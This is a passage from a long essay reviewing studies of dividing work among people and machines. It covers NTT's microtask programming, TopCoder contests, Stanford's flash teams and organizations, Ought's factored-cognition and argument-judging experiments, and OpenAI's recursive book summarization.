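The software engineer wrote tests of the whole program, based on the use cases and screen designs. The tests revealed a few minor defects, some in his micro-specifications and some in the crowd's code, but Saito and colleagues don't give the number. They report in their results that the engineer fixed all of the defects, but in their description of the process they write that crowd workers fixed some. Because the engineer also wrote the specifications that the crowd followed, he could have misunderstood a requirement and made the same mistake in both the specification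 and the test. The application's users had not yet done acceptance testing, which would have been the next check.

### The engineer's share of the work

Saito and colleagues estimate that the requirements engineer spent 40 hours on the basic design. The software engineer spent about 40 hours preparing specifications and microtasks, and another 40 on system testing. The preparation averaged 48 minutes for each of the 50 microtasks, within the range workers reported for completing a server task. Some of this was design work that any project needs, but writing a microtask properly still took about as long as doing one. By comparison, a worker in the question tree would have 15 minutes for all five subquestions.

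The engineer could have written the whole program himself, and he could have completed the same tasks faster than the crowd did because he knew the design. He still felt that the crowd had reduced his workload. While the workers wrote code, he prepared specifications and tests for the next round.

The engineer found it difficult to decide how much detail to include and, with no established method to follow, worked by trial and error. For the server, he looked for the smallest behaviors that someone could test separately, but he found complex behavior hard to describe in text alone. For the pages, he tried to identify the least information a worker would need. He couldn't predict how long workers would take to understand his specifications. He included a lot of detail in the specifications for page components, and those tasks took much longer than he had expected. Three workers still found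 some specifications unclear, and one wanted diagrams.

NTT also had no system that automatically reran all the tests after each change to the program. The engineer said this made assembling the parts much slower. Better tools could remove that delay, but he would still have to work out what a stranger needed to know.

### Tasks left for somebody else

The six workers liked being free to choose or skip tasks. But one felt no duty to take on microtasks because he assumed somebody else would complete them. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and researchers have since reported it in teams of AI agents. Two other workers didn't know whether any tasks remained and said they would have done them if asked. Two did not feel they belonged to the project and would have preferred assigned tasks with deadlines.

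The engineers had trouble estimating progress because nobody knew when the workers would have time. Kondo, Saito and colleagues later interviewed a crowd worker and a dedicated developer from the project for *Challenges and Future Research Direction for Microtask Programming in Industry* (2022). The developer had been nervous throughout because responsibility was so concentrated, and questions from the crowd added to the pressure. In an office, the developer could have seen whether a colleague was waiting for an answer or had gone to lunch, but online, every question seemed urgent.

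Two interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest why most of the crowd workers had not minded the lack of face-to-face contact. The workers could concentrate on their own tasks because somebody else was dealing with the questions and watching the whole project.

### Two further projects

Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2024) followed projects at two companies, which they call X and Y, in *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask*. A pomodoro is 25 minutes of work followed by a five-minute break. The dedicated employees again handled the architecture and wrote the micro-specifications. There were no meetings, and microtask workers could not contact each other. They could ask the dedicated employees questions only in writing.

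| | NTT | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Accounting application | Web application for a bus company | Bot for a business chat service |
| Microtask workers | 6 employees | 8 freelancers | 9 employees |
| Dedicated employees | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Micro-specifications | 50 | 41 | 31 |
| Total lines of code | 7,948 | 5,715 | 1,247 |
| Share written by microtask workers | 36% | 56% | 71% |
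| Submissions rejected | 16 of 66 | 16 of 51 | 0 of 31 |

Microtask workers contributed most to the bot, which was the smallest program and had no pages to build. That fits the division of work at NTT, though three projects are too few to separate the effect of a program's size from the effect of its type.

Workers at company Y cancelled 27 attempts at tasks they had started, while nobody at company X cancelled any. The cancelled attempts never reached a reviewer, which makes the absence of rejections at company Y less impressive.

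The cancellations also affect the study's main finding, that workers completed about 80 percent of implementation tasks within two hours. At company Y, 47 of 58 attempts ended within that time, but workers abandoned 27 of the 58. If all 11 of the longer attempts ended in finished work, only 20 of the 31 finished tasks, or 65 percent, took less than two hours. The share would be higher if workers abandoned any of the longer attempts.

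Some workers were happy to know nothing about the wider project. One had children and could finish a task after they had gone to sleep. Others thought the lack of context had hurt their work. An employee at company Y said that knowing the application's purpose and use cases would have let them test with realistic input. A freelancer suspected that other workers had misunderstood the specifications, and wished there had been a meeting to resolve this. Saito and colleagues report no defect counts for either program, so it is unclear whether these gaps in understanding led to errors that the reviews missed.

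Motivation was again a problem. Half of the freelancers and two-thirds of the employees said they had not stayed motivated. The freelancers earned money for each completed task, whereas the employees received only their usual salaries, which may explain some of the difference.

### TopCoder and its co-pilots

TopCoder, founded in 2000, gives programming work to outsiders through contests. It divides a client's project into parts, and anyone in its online community can compete to produce one. Other members score the entries, and the winner and usually the runner-up receive prizes. Each part takes days, so it is not a microtask, but contestants still write pieces of a program they don't know, and someone else has to divide the work and combine the results.

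According to the business magazine CFO, TopCoder's employees originally designed each application and broke it into modules. They took about half of the modules from the company's library of existing software and ran contests for the rest. By 2010, TopCoder had more than 225,000 developers and over 40 clients, according to *TopCoder (A)* (Lakhani, Garvin and Lonstein, 2012).

To save money, TopCoder later handed much of the coordination to "co-pilots", experienced members who had done well on the site. A co-pilot sets up and manages the contests, passes information between the customer and the contestants, and helps choose the winners. NTT's researchers had this role in mind when they assigned their software engineer to divide and assemble the work.

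In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2014), Stol and Fitzgerald studied a large technology company, which they called TPI, that used TopCoder. TPI wanted a web version of a tool that its field engineers used to move the contents of a customer's old machines onto new ones. The new version had 128 panels, according to Fitzgerald's *Crowdsourcing Software Development* (2022). Stol, Caglayan and Fitzgerald extended the study in *Competition-Based Crowdsourcing Software Development* (2017) with data on 13,602 contests from across TopCoder.

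TPI used much the same criteria as NTT to choose work for the crowd. It gave TopCoder self-contained parts that its own staff had no time for and that needed little knowledge of TPI's business. TPI's developers kept the core software that carried out the migrations. TPI also hoped that outsiders would make inventive use of HTML5, a web technology its staff had little experience with. But it allowed only features that worked in every browser, which made the product more uniform and ruled out most of what might have been new.

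Preparing the contests took far more writing than TPI was used to. Its developers knew the company's coding standards from experience, and the written documentation was scattered. TPI had to make everything explicit for outsiders. Its staff wrote 1,061 pages of specifications for 44 completed contests, about 24 pages each, and believed that the same work in-house would have needed almost no extra documentation. Naur thought programmers carried this kind of knowledge around with them. TPI was able to write much of it down, but doing so took considerable work.

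The 24 pages still left some questions unanswered, so a senior architect at TPI had to reply to contestants on TopCoder's forums every day. Delivery dates slipped if replies were late. The architect estimated that this took at least twice as long as answering questions from colleagues. Two more architects joined the project, along with a program manager for TPI's work with TopCoder and another for the tool itself. After some problems, TPI also replaced its co-pilot with a more proactive one.

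TPI revised its plans every few weeks, but each contest had a fixed specification, which was part of the difficulty. "We are an agile shop and we are used to changing our minds," the architect said. Contestants could be working from a decision that TPI dropped by the next contest. Parnas had warned about such late changes, and the earlier experiments on crowds had left them out.

### Errors at TPI

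TPI wanted contestants to test their work against the real core software, but the core wasn't ready in time. Most used stubs instead, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers. Code can work with a stub and still fail with the real system, so using stubs delayed the discovery of integration errors. TPI later gave contestants a virtual machine containing a sample of the core so they could find these errors themselves.

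TPI ran up to five contests at once to save time. Some of the parts depended on one another, and the finished code contained duplicated functions, which is roughly what one would expect from Conway's law when the developers of different parts never talk. Across the whole site, contests also drew slightly less interest when customers ran more of them in parallel.

Bugs that TPI had found and fixed came back when the code went out for another contest. Different people usually worked on the code each time, and TPI partly blamed the way they used version control. The company's divisional technology chief called its dealings with the crowd "a fleeting relationship". A few people entered several contests, but they didn't build up the knowledge of the product that an employee would.

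The best entry in every contest scored at least 78 out of 100, but when Stol and Fitzgerald collected their data, TPI had recorded 506 issues with the delivered software. Of these, 139 were still open, and new ones were arriving faster as more contests ended. Many issues were cosmetic, and the researchers did not separate integration errors from faults within a single part, so the totals can't show how many problems appeared only when TPI combined the parts.

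TopCoder's rules also let known defects through. TPI had five days to accept or reject each entry as a whole, which was often too little time to test it fully. It tended to accept entries with faults because rejecting them might discourage people from entering later contests. A 30-day warranty helped little because TPI's own developers had usually changed the code by the time a correction arrived.

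The crowd was also smaller than TopCoder's membership suggested. Only 37 of the 182 people who registered for TPI's contests submitted anything, and ten of the 44 contests drew only one entry. TPI had used a false name to protect its plans, which may have put off programmers who wanted a famous client on their record.

### What TopCoder claimed and what TPI paid

TopCoder's own figures are much more favorable. The company told CFO that it delivered applications 100 days sooner than the industry norm, at half the cost and at least twice the quality. It later advertised a 62 percent reduction in development costs. A vice president at Verisign, an internet security company, was skeptical at first but became enthusiastic, and Verisign went on to use TopCoder for several kinds of software.

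For the figures in CFO, TopCoder compared its work with predictions from COCOMO, a model that estimates how much effort a program should take, mainly from its size. No second team built the same applications in the usual way for comparison. The savings may have come partly from the software library. If half of an application's modules already exist, the cost should fall sharply whether or not contests are an efficient way to write the other half. TPI couldn't benefit from the library because it didn't suit the technology TPI had already built.

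A contest with a first prize of $1,000 typically cost TPI $7,200. The winner could earn a bonus of up to $200, and the runner-up received $500. Another $450 went into a fund for regular contestants. TPI also paid $50 for a check of the specification, $800 for reviewers and $600 for the co-pilot. Including the first prize, this came to $3,600, and TopCoder charged the same amount again as commission. TPI paid a platform fee of $30,000 a month on top of this.

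Fitzgerald puts the whole project at $650,000, or about $5,100 a panel, over 215 days. That cost excludes the time TPI's staff spent on specifications and coordination. But TPI did not also build a version in-house, so we can't conclude from its bill that TopCoder was more expensive than in-house development. It is also unclear whether TopCoder's figures include the time customers spend writing specifications, which was one of the largest burdens at TPI.

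Stol and colleagues compared TPI's contests with others on the site. Length and average scores did not differ significantly, although TPI's best entries scored lower. This makes it less likely that TPI had bad luck with its contestants. The site's records don't include what other customers spent on preparation or how well their finished programs worked. The researchers' evidence on these points came only from TPI, through its documents and interviews with its managers and technical staff, but not with contestants or co-pilots. Those interviewed may have blamed contestants for faults in their own specifications.

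NTT's study has the opposite bias, if any. Its authors included NTT employees and two of the researchers who had developed microtask programming, so they had reason to hope it would work. Still, one success is enough to show that microtasks can contribute to a real business application, and the test for micro-specification A shows how one kind of failure happens. Researchers would need many projects or a longer version of the controlled experiment to learn how often such failures happen, or whether undivided work would have been cheaper.

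At NTT, X, Y and TPI, employees decided how to divide the work and kept the parts that needed the most knowledge of the whole program. The outcomes depend on that choice as well as on the crowd. None of the companies tried giving the crowd the data model, so more cases like these would not establish what crowds can do with the hardest parts of a program.

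## Studies of expert crowd teams and their workflows

When divided work goes badly, the workers may have lacked skill, or the plan may have been wrong and impossible to change. Studies of microtask crowds can rarely separate these explanations. Researchers at Stanford University came closer to doing so by hiring experienced designers, programmers and other specialists, giving them hours instead of minutes for each task, and showing them the whole plan. If such experts still get stuck, a lack of skill or time is unlikely to be the main reason.

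### Plans made of blocks

The Stanford group began with flash teams, in which paid freelancers come together for one project and follow a workflow written in advance. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues built these workflows from "blocks". Each block describes one task, the skills it needs, how long it should take, and its input and output. The output of one block becomes the input of the next.

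Their main example starts with a drawing on a napkin. A designer turns the drawing into a mockup of each screen, a researcher checks the mockup for common usability problems, and the designer revises it. A developer then builds a working prototype. The researcher tests it with at least three people, and the developer fixes whatever gave them trouble.

Foundry, the group's website for running flash teams, shows the blocks on a timeline that everyone can see. When a worker finishes a block, Foundry notifies the next worker to start. If a block runs late, Foundry requests a new estimate and emails revised starting times to everyone whose work depends on it. Each block has a "directly responsible individual", a team member who settles disagreements and makes sure the task gets done. Retelny and colleagues added this role to prevent the diffusion of responsibility that appeared in NTT's project.

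Some blocks can begin before the previous one ends. For example, the researcher can send the designer each usability problem as soon as they find it, instead of waiting to send the full list. The designer may have to redo some work when the rest of the list arrives, but the two can talk while both are still working, which reduces misunderstandings. A block can also take on extra workers. In one project, a developer building a social networking site hired a specialist to connect it to Facebook.

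Three napkin sketches became prototypes, which each took 18 to 31.5 hours of work and cost about $740 to $1,270. A larger project combined nine flash teams to make an online course website with three video lessons for $3,801. Three of the teams each designed a page, and the homepage team passed its "design language", the visual style for the whole site, to the others while they worked. This kept the site coherent, but only because whoever wrote the workflow had realized that the pages would need to share a style.

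Foundry could also propose a workflow. The user chose a starting point and a goal, and a planning program looked for a chain of blocks from earlier projects in which each output matched the next input. In one example, a theater costume designer, an illustrator and a 3D modeler work in sequence to turn a photograph into a video game character. The program compared only labels such as "character art", and two blocks can share a label but still not fit together. Retelny and colleagues left the user to check that the chain made sense.

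### Six teams build a party planner

Retelny and colleagues tested whether the workflow helped by randomly assigning 22 freelancers to six teams and giving every team a sketch of a simple website for planning parties. All the teams had to follow the napkin-sketch design process and finish within 13 hours, though the researchers let them run over. Three teams received the workflow, while the other three saw a single long task in Foundry and had to plan the work themselves. Both groups had a chat window and a shared folder.

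| Team | Members | Total work (hours:minutes) | Time from start to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With workflow | 4 | 11:02 | 17:16 | $212 |
| With workflow | 3 | 13:52 | 24:10 | $365 |
| With workflow | 5 | 14:13 | 23:51 | $216 |
| Self-managed | 4 | 14:30 | 37:03 | $322 |
| Self-managed | 3 | 29:20 | 12:24 | $613 |
| Self-managed | 3 | 27:30 | 37:01 | $431 |

The teams with a workflow averaged 13 hours of work, 45 percent less than the self-managed teams, which averaged almost 24. The paper's abstract rounds this saving to half. All six websites were good enough, but Retelny and colleagues did not report whether one group's websites were better than the other's.

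Each of the three teams with a workflow used less labor than any of the three teams without one. This is the most extreme of the 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three, so the one-tailed p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest this test can give with so few teams. A two-tailed test would give 0.10. The slowest workflow team beat the fastest self-managed team by only 17 minutes.

The result also depends on whether the client wants to save time or money. One self-managed team worked closely together throughout and produced a high-quality website at great expense. This was probably the $613 team, which used the most labor but finished in under 12.5 hours, nearly five hours sooner than the next-fastest team.

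Designers accounted for about 40 percent of the extra work in the self-managed teams, even though the job needed less design than programming. Retelny and colleagues noticed that people often invented work while waiting for a colleague, which was expensive because the freelancers charged by the hour. Part of the saving may therefore have come from telling people when to stop. The workflow also stated how long each task should take, and times for the same block varied little between teams, perhaps because workers aimed for the stated time.

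Better planning probably also helped. Some of the self-managed teams put tasks in the wrong order and tested the mockup on users instead of the software, which they never evaluated. One team did not coordinate, and its members found the project extremely frustrating. The self-managed teams' success depended largely on whether somebody on the team could manage a project, since expertise in design or programming was not enough.

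But the workflow teams were following a plan that the researchers had already tried on three projects, while the self-managed teams had to devise one with strangers. Retelny and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed a comparison with teams led by project managers. They also didn't count the time it took to write the workflow. The workflow saved teams an average of 10 hours and 45 minutes, so writing one for a single project would save time overall only if it took less than that. The preparation becomes worthwhile when many projects can use the same plan.

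The Stanford experiment had three teams in each condition, so one difficult team could also have changed the averages. In a field experiment with freelancers, *Team Production in International Labor Markets* (Lyons, 2016) found that working as a team improved results when members came from the same country and worsened them when they did not, apparently because mixed teams had trouble communicating. A workflow that replaces some conversation with handoffs might help mixed teams most, but the Stanford experiment was too small to show this.

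### When the plan no longer fits

A party planner is a small product with a standard design process, but the 2014 paper still contained signs of trouble. When a project did not go as expected, teams tended to look for a solution within their assigned tasks, and Foundry did little to help them depart from the plan.

Three members of the group examined this problem in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018). They studied 22 workers in six teams that used workflows for web development, analyzing activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself. (The party planner experiment also had 22 workers in six teams, but only three of those teams had a workflow.) The workflows again helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also stopped workers from changing their plans when the work required it.

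Michael Bernstein, who also helped design Soylent, described the failure in *Flash Teams as the Future of Work* (Valentine, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), an interview on the website of Upwork, formerly oDesk. He said teams with a fixed plan would carry on with it, "creating more and more compounding problems for each other". His colleague Melissa Valentine recalled teams that kept to a script after the work had changed because they had no built-in way to revise the script.

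In *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017), published before either of these papers, the group made a similar admission. The researchers first tried flash teams on more open-ended projects, and the teams "kept failing" because nobody could divide those projects completely in advance. The paper does not report how many teams failed or how closely their projects resembled the later successes, so the failures are a reason to doubt fixed plans but do not show how often such plans fail.

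These accounts suggest that a fixed division of work can fail even when the workers are skilled. A good designer who is given the wrong task may do it well, and the next person will then build on the result.

### Fixed workflows or all workflows

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* draws on organizational research, which holds that any sufficiently complex goal requires open-ended adaptation, meaning changes that nobody could have listed beforehand. It argues that fixed workflows prevent such changes, so complex work may remain permanently out of reach for crowds that rely on them.

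*Flash Organizations* describes complex, open-ended goals as ones whose steps are hard to specify in advance. If that is what "complex" means, a fixed plan fails at complex work by definition, and the interesting question is how much real work is complex in this sense. The research group's answer changed. In 2014, it presented website prototypes as complex, interdependent work that flash teams could do. By 2017, it described interface prototyping as a more targeted kind of success and reserved "open-ended" for larger projects.

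Not all workflows follow a fixed sequence. CrowdCode created new microtasks as its program changed, and Turkomatic let workers write the subtasks during the work. In a question tree, a person can read one answer before deciding what to ask next. Results from six teams that followed a fixed sequence cannot show what these other workflows can do.

Even flash teams could change their plans to some extent, since the person paying for the work could pause a project, edit the workflow and resume. But the workers, who usually knew best what was going wrong, could not edit the workflow. The trouble may have come less from having a workflow than from not letting the workers change it.

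A defender of the broader claim could reply that someone also has to write the rules for creating tasks, and those rules can respond only to the kinds of surprise their designers thought of. CrowdCode had a microtask for updating a function after its inputs changed, but none for deciding which units the whole program should use. Letting workers write any task they like removes that limit, but *Flash Organizations* points out that crowd workers often lack the context to do it well and make inconsistent or illogical changes. *Mechanical Novel* (2016) notes that changing one part of a piece of work may require changes to other parts at any time. A worker who can see only one part doesn't know which others to change.

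*Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings* (2021) is consistent with the Stanford failures. It found that on a creative task, crowd teams that controlled how they collaborated outperformed two arrangements without that control. The task was very different from the party planner task, where the result appears to be the opposite. The creative work did not divide easily into small pieces, and every worker needed to know the main story. The workers' control was also limited, because the researchers decided the timing and number of rounds.

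The evidence therefore counts against plans that workers cannot revise, at least for projects where important information arrives late. It does not rule out workflows whose rules let people change them. The Stanford group's own remedy was such a workflow, if the term is defined broadly.

### Organizations that members can edit

Valentine and colleagues replaced the fixed sequence with a flash organization, which uses roles and a hierarchy to coordinate work as the tasks change. They borrowed the idea from film crews and disaster response teams. A camera operator who joins a crew of strangers knows what a director does and whom to ask about lighting. A flash organization similarly has a leader, usually with team leads below and ordinary members below them. Completed work goes up one level for approval.

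Any member can propose a change to tasks, deadlines, roles, teams or the hierarchy itself. The method comes from the way programmers manage shared code:

1. The member makes a copy of the organization's current plan in Foundry and edits it.
2. Foundry marks the differences between the copy and the original.
3. The member sends the changes as a "pull request" to the person one level up. Everyone can see the request in a shared chat channel and discuss it.
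4. The reviewer accepts or rejects it.
5. Foundry adds accepted changes to the main plan, hires people for any new roles and notifies those affected. If two changes conflict, the reviewer decides between them.

Hiring had to be fast for this to work. Freelancers qualified for a role by completing a trial task that took one to three hours, and an expert checked the results. When a job came up, Foundry emailed everyone who had qualified, and the first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and decide. The median automatic hire took just under 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed candidates themselves.

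Valentine and colleagues recruited three leaders with projects of their own and gave each a budget and six weeks:

| | EMS Trauma Report | True Story | Enterprise Workshop Planning Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | A medical student | The makers of a card game | A member of a technology lab at Accenture, a consulting firm |
| Product | Tablet app and hospital website for reporting injuries from an ambulance | Storytelling card game with an app | Website for planning workshops with clients |
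| Spending | $46,191 | $6,650 | $36,604 |
| Changes to the organization | 335 | 113 | 118 |
| Proposed by leaders | 7% | 21% | 67% |
| Proposed by team leads | 93% | 48% | 18% |
| Proposed by other members | 0% | 31% | 15% |

In all, 93 freelancers spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks and wrote 52,000 lines of code. The median task took about three hours. All three leaders were satisfied, and three outside experts judged each product acceptable. These projects were far larger than the party planner, which took as many hours as one person works in two or three days.

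There was almost one change for every task, 566 in all. Many of these changes were part of writing the plan in the first place, since the leaders began with rough ideas and added tasks as they went. Other changes only gave someone more time. The total is therefore weaker evidence of the need to adapt than it seems, and it does not show how many times a careful initial plan would have failed.

On the ambulance project, developers had been working on the app for some time when several pointed out that they could not continue without a back end, the part of the system that stores and delivers the data. Within an hour, the leader had hired three people to build one. The episode shows that it is useful to be able to repair a bad plan. It is not evidence that a good plan was impossible, because an experienced software manager would have included a back end from the start.

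The leader later showed an early prototype to local users and learned from them that the app needed a redesign to handle the most serious injuries. Team leads then proposed 15 more tasks. A fixed workflow could have included a block for user testing and another for corrections, as the napkin-sketch workflow did, but nobody could have written those 15 tasks before hearing from the users.

Flexibility also had drawbacks. Some workers wished that the leaders had planned more carefully and changed direction less often. The Accenture project started with vague requirements, grew after users saw the prototype, and was scaled back when the leader feared running out of time and money. For very small changes, such as fixing individual bugs, workers stopped updating the plan in Foundry and coordinated among themselves.

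Valentine and colleagues set out to show that such projects were possible, and three finished products are enough to establish that. But because the study had no comparison group, there is no way to determine whether the pull requests were responsible for the results, or whether a good leader with the same budget and a chat channel would have done equally well.

### Who saw the whole project

The card game is an unusually clear case of lost coherence. Its makers hired 12 poets to write a short poem for each card, then realized on reading the poems that they wanted a single tone throughout. A reviewer looking at one poem at a time would have found nothing to correct. The makers hired another poet, the "Chief Poetry Officer", to review the poems and make them consistent. Brooks would have recommended this solution, because it made one person responsible for the style.

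In each organization, a few people who could see most of the work made the main decisions. At Accenture, the leader proposed two-thirds of the changes. On the ambulance project, the medical student knew what the app was for, but the lead Android developer became the organization's leader in practice and drew up much of the plan. TopCoder's co-pilots had a similar job, though a contest's specification could not change partway through.

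Ordinary members proposed only about 9 percent of the changes across the three projects, while leaders proposed 22 percent, according to the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the two figures. The count credits only the person who submitted each request, so it misses members who noticed a problem and told their team lead. The developers who needed a back end, for example, influenced the plan whether or not they submitted anything. Still, giving members the right to propose changes did not spread the planning work evenly.

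Two episodes at Accenture also support the view that dividing work and doing it are separate skills. The lead back-end developer had trouble making a plan, so the leader put somebody else in charge and asked the developer to keep coding. On the design team, the leader disliked one designer's mockups but thought the designer was good at leading people, so the leader made the designer a team lead and gave the remaining drawing tasks to others. These are one manager's judgments about two people, but they are more direct evidence than the Mechanical Turk trials provided.

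Roles changed quickly, but leaders often rehired people who already knew the project, even though they could have hired strangers for every new task. Rehiring saved time explaining the project, as Naur's argument would predict. Valentine and colleagues accept a similar limit on their method, since they expect traditional organizations to do better where the work depends on years of familiarity, as with Google's enormous codebase.

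### Software that suggests the next hire

Valentine and Bernstein have since written a book for managers, also called *Flash Teams* (2025), in which AI has a larger role. In an accompanying essay, *Leading the Future of Work*, they write that AI can be used to recruit the right people and to help manage and develop the team. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), also titled *Flash Teams* (2025), Valentine said that AI systems can increasingly suggest which roles to fill and in what order, based on what similar projects needed.

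Foundry's planning program did something similar in 2014 when it chained together blocks from old projects. Generative AI can work with ordinary descriptions instead of matching labels, so it should suggest plans for a much wider range of work. But advice based on past projects is most useful when the new project resembles them. The flash organizations had trouble with what was particular to their projects, such as the injuries that ambulance crews needed to report.

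Valentine and Bernstein have not proposed removing the coordinator. In the same interview, Valentine said that people often begin by hiring a technical lead, who works out what the project involves and which roles to fill next. She compared the project manager to the general contractor on a building site, whose experience the client has to rely on. In the Upwork interview, Bernstein still considered it an open question whether AI could warn a team of trouble before it happens. He expected somebody to remain responsible for the finished product, including any mistakes an AI agent made in it.

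## Experiments on factored cognition with human workers

In a flash organization, a few people could see most of the project, but factored cognition has to work without anyone in that position. Ought tested factored cognition by having people stand in for the AI models, starting with a relay of programmers.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran the relay for Ought with problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The first player received a problem, a code editor and a shared document for notes. After ten minutes, a new player took over the code and notes, and the relay continued until a player found an answer the website accepted. Unlike workers in a question tree, the players could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, but they had little time to read it.

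Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems. The attempts took about 47 hours, and four problems were solved. The organizers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could have solved 31 problems in 47 hours.

That comparison makes the relay look worse than it was. The average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 received fewer than five turns, so many relays stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Some players could not have solved the problems in any amount of time. The players' answer to one unsolved problem was off by only 0.00000001, and they solved a different problem, Prize Strings, in three turns. Nobody measured how long the same players would take alone, so the organizers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was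 probably less efficient.

The relay worked best when a player could do the next step without understanding the whole problem. For example, one problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A player could write this check in ten minutes and test it on known primes. Later players only needed to know that it took a number and returned yes or no.

A problem called Pandigital Step Numbers did not split as well. It asks how many numbers below a certain limit contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighboring digits that differ by one. The players' program kept a record of which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The bug was still there after a relay of 41 players. To find it, a player had to understand both the counting method and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Project Euler checks only the final answer, so a wrong answer gave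 no clue to which line was at fault.

Notes helped some players and slowed others down. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document that described everything others had tried but contained no suggested next step, and spent the whole turn reading it. Players began labeling their notes and crossing out old ones so newcomers would know what to skip. Some used their turns to tidy the document and list the next steps. Ought thought it helped to plan for the next player, write tests for parts of the problem and mark which tasks were ready to start. But players usually needed several turns to learn to act as coordinators, preparing work for others instead of solving as much as they could themselves.

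Ought called its early experiments exploratory and did not intend them to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Goldhaber later said that the relay had not been particularly informative on that question, because its failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Question trees with human workers

On Ought's other website, Mosaic, people worked through actual question trees. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from AI research organizations such as OpenAI. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds per turn.

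Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The short turns also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters each worker could read and write. To save time, it added "oracles", participants with all the background information who directly answered the subquestions Ought expected to learn least from. This let the others concentrate on the harder parts of the tree, but a finished tree no longer showed what weak workers could do by themselves.

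Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

In March 2019, Ought switched from dividing up the work of producing answers to dividing up the work of judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If an AI system can already produce good answers, people only need a way to recognize them.

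In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge chose between their answers in the same way. The experts could not misquote the review.

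Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but participants developed tactics that suited this game's rules and were unlikely to work elsewhere. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategies intensively. The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on a single tree over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought then had the experts agree to explore only one branch. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

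### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was simpler. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each that they considered at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. An expert also wrote an argument for every claim, including the false ones. Some arguments supported the claim directly with quotations, while others used subclaims, each supported by its own quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

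Judges who had not read the review each saw one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges assessed each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so a single weak step was enough to reject it. Ought collected 2,722 judgments:

| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct decisions |
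|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The arguments helped people do better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about half the time. But adding a level of subclaims made little difference, and Ought could not tell whether it had improved the results. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that deeper trees let people judge harder questions, though one extra level is a weak test.

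The percentages also overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data. With two other rules for combining the judgments, the method was right on 59 and 55 percent of the claims with subclaims. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Some mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. Clues to their age, such as a college degree, were scattered through the review, so the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

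Other mistakes resembled integration errors. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic view of history. The error was in the step from the subclaims to the conclusion. Judges examined that step and missed the error, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

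Ought ended its experiments on judging arguments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, initially a tool for making forecasts. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant, but that "human work is too expensive" for this. Elicit later became a research assistant and kept the idea of dividing questions. In 2022, Ought gave the example of finding out whether a study was double-blind by asking an AI model simpler questions, such as whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo.

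### Summaries of summaries

By then, OpenAI had tried recursive division on whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model that could not read a whole novel at once, to summarize books in stages. The model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. While summarizing a passage, it could also see summaries of earlier text. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could judge most of the work without reading the book, because each summary only had to match the short text it came from.

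To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. About 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average score for human-written summaries, and about 15 percent scored 5.

The summaries usually included important events, but they often read like lists of events instead of a coherent account. Some errors came from dividing the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given too little of it and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that an early detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until the ending. Later stages cannot restore such a detail if the first summary leaves it out.

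### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

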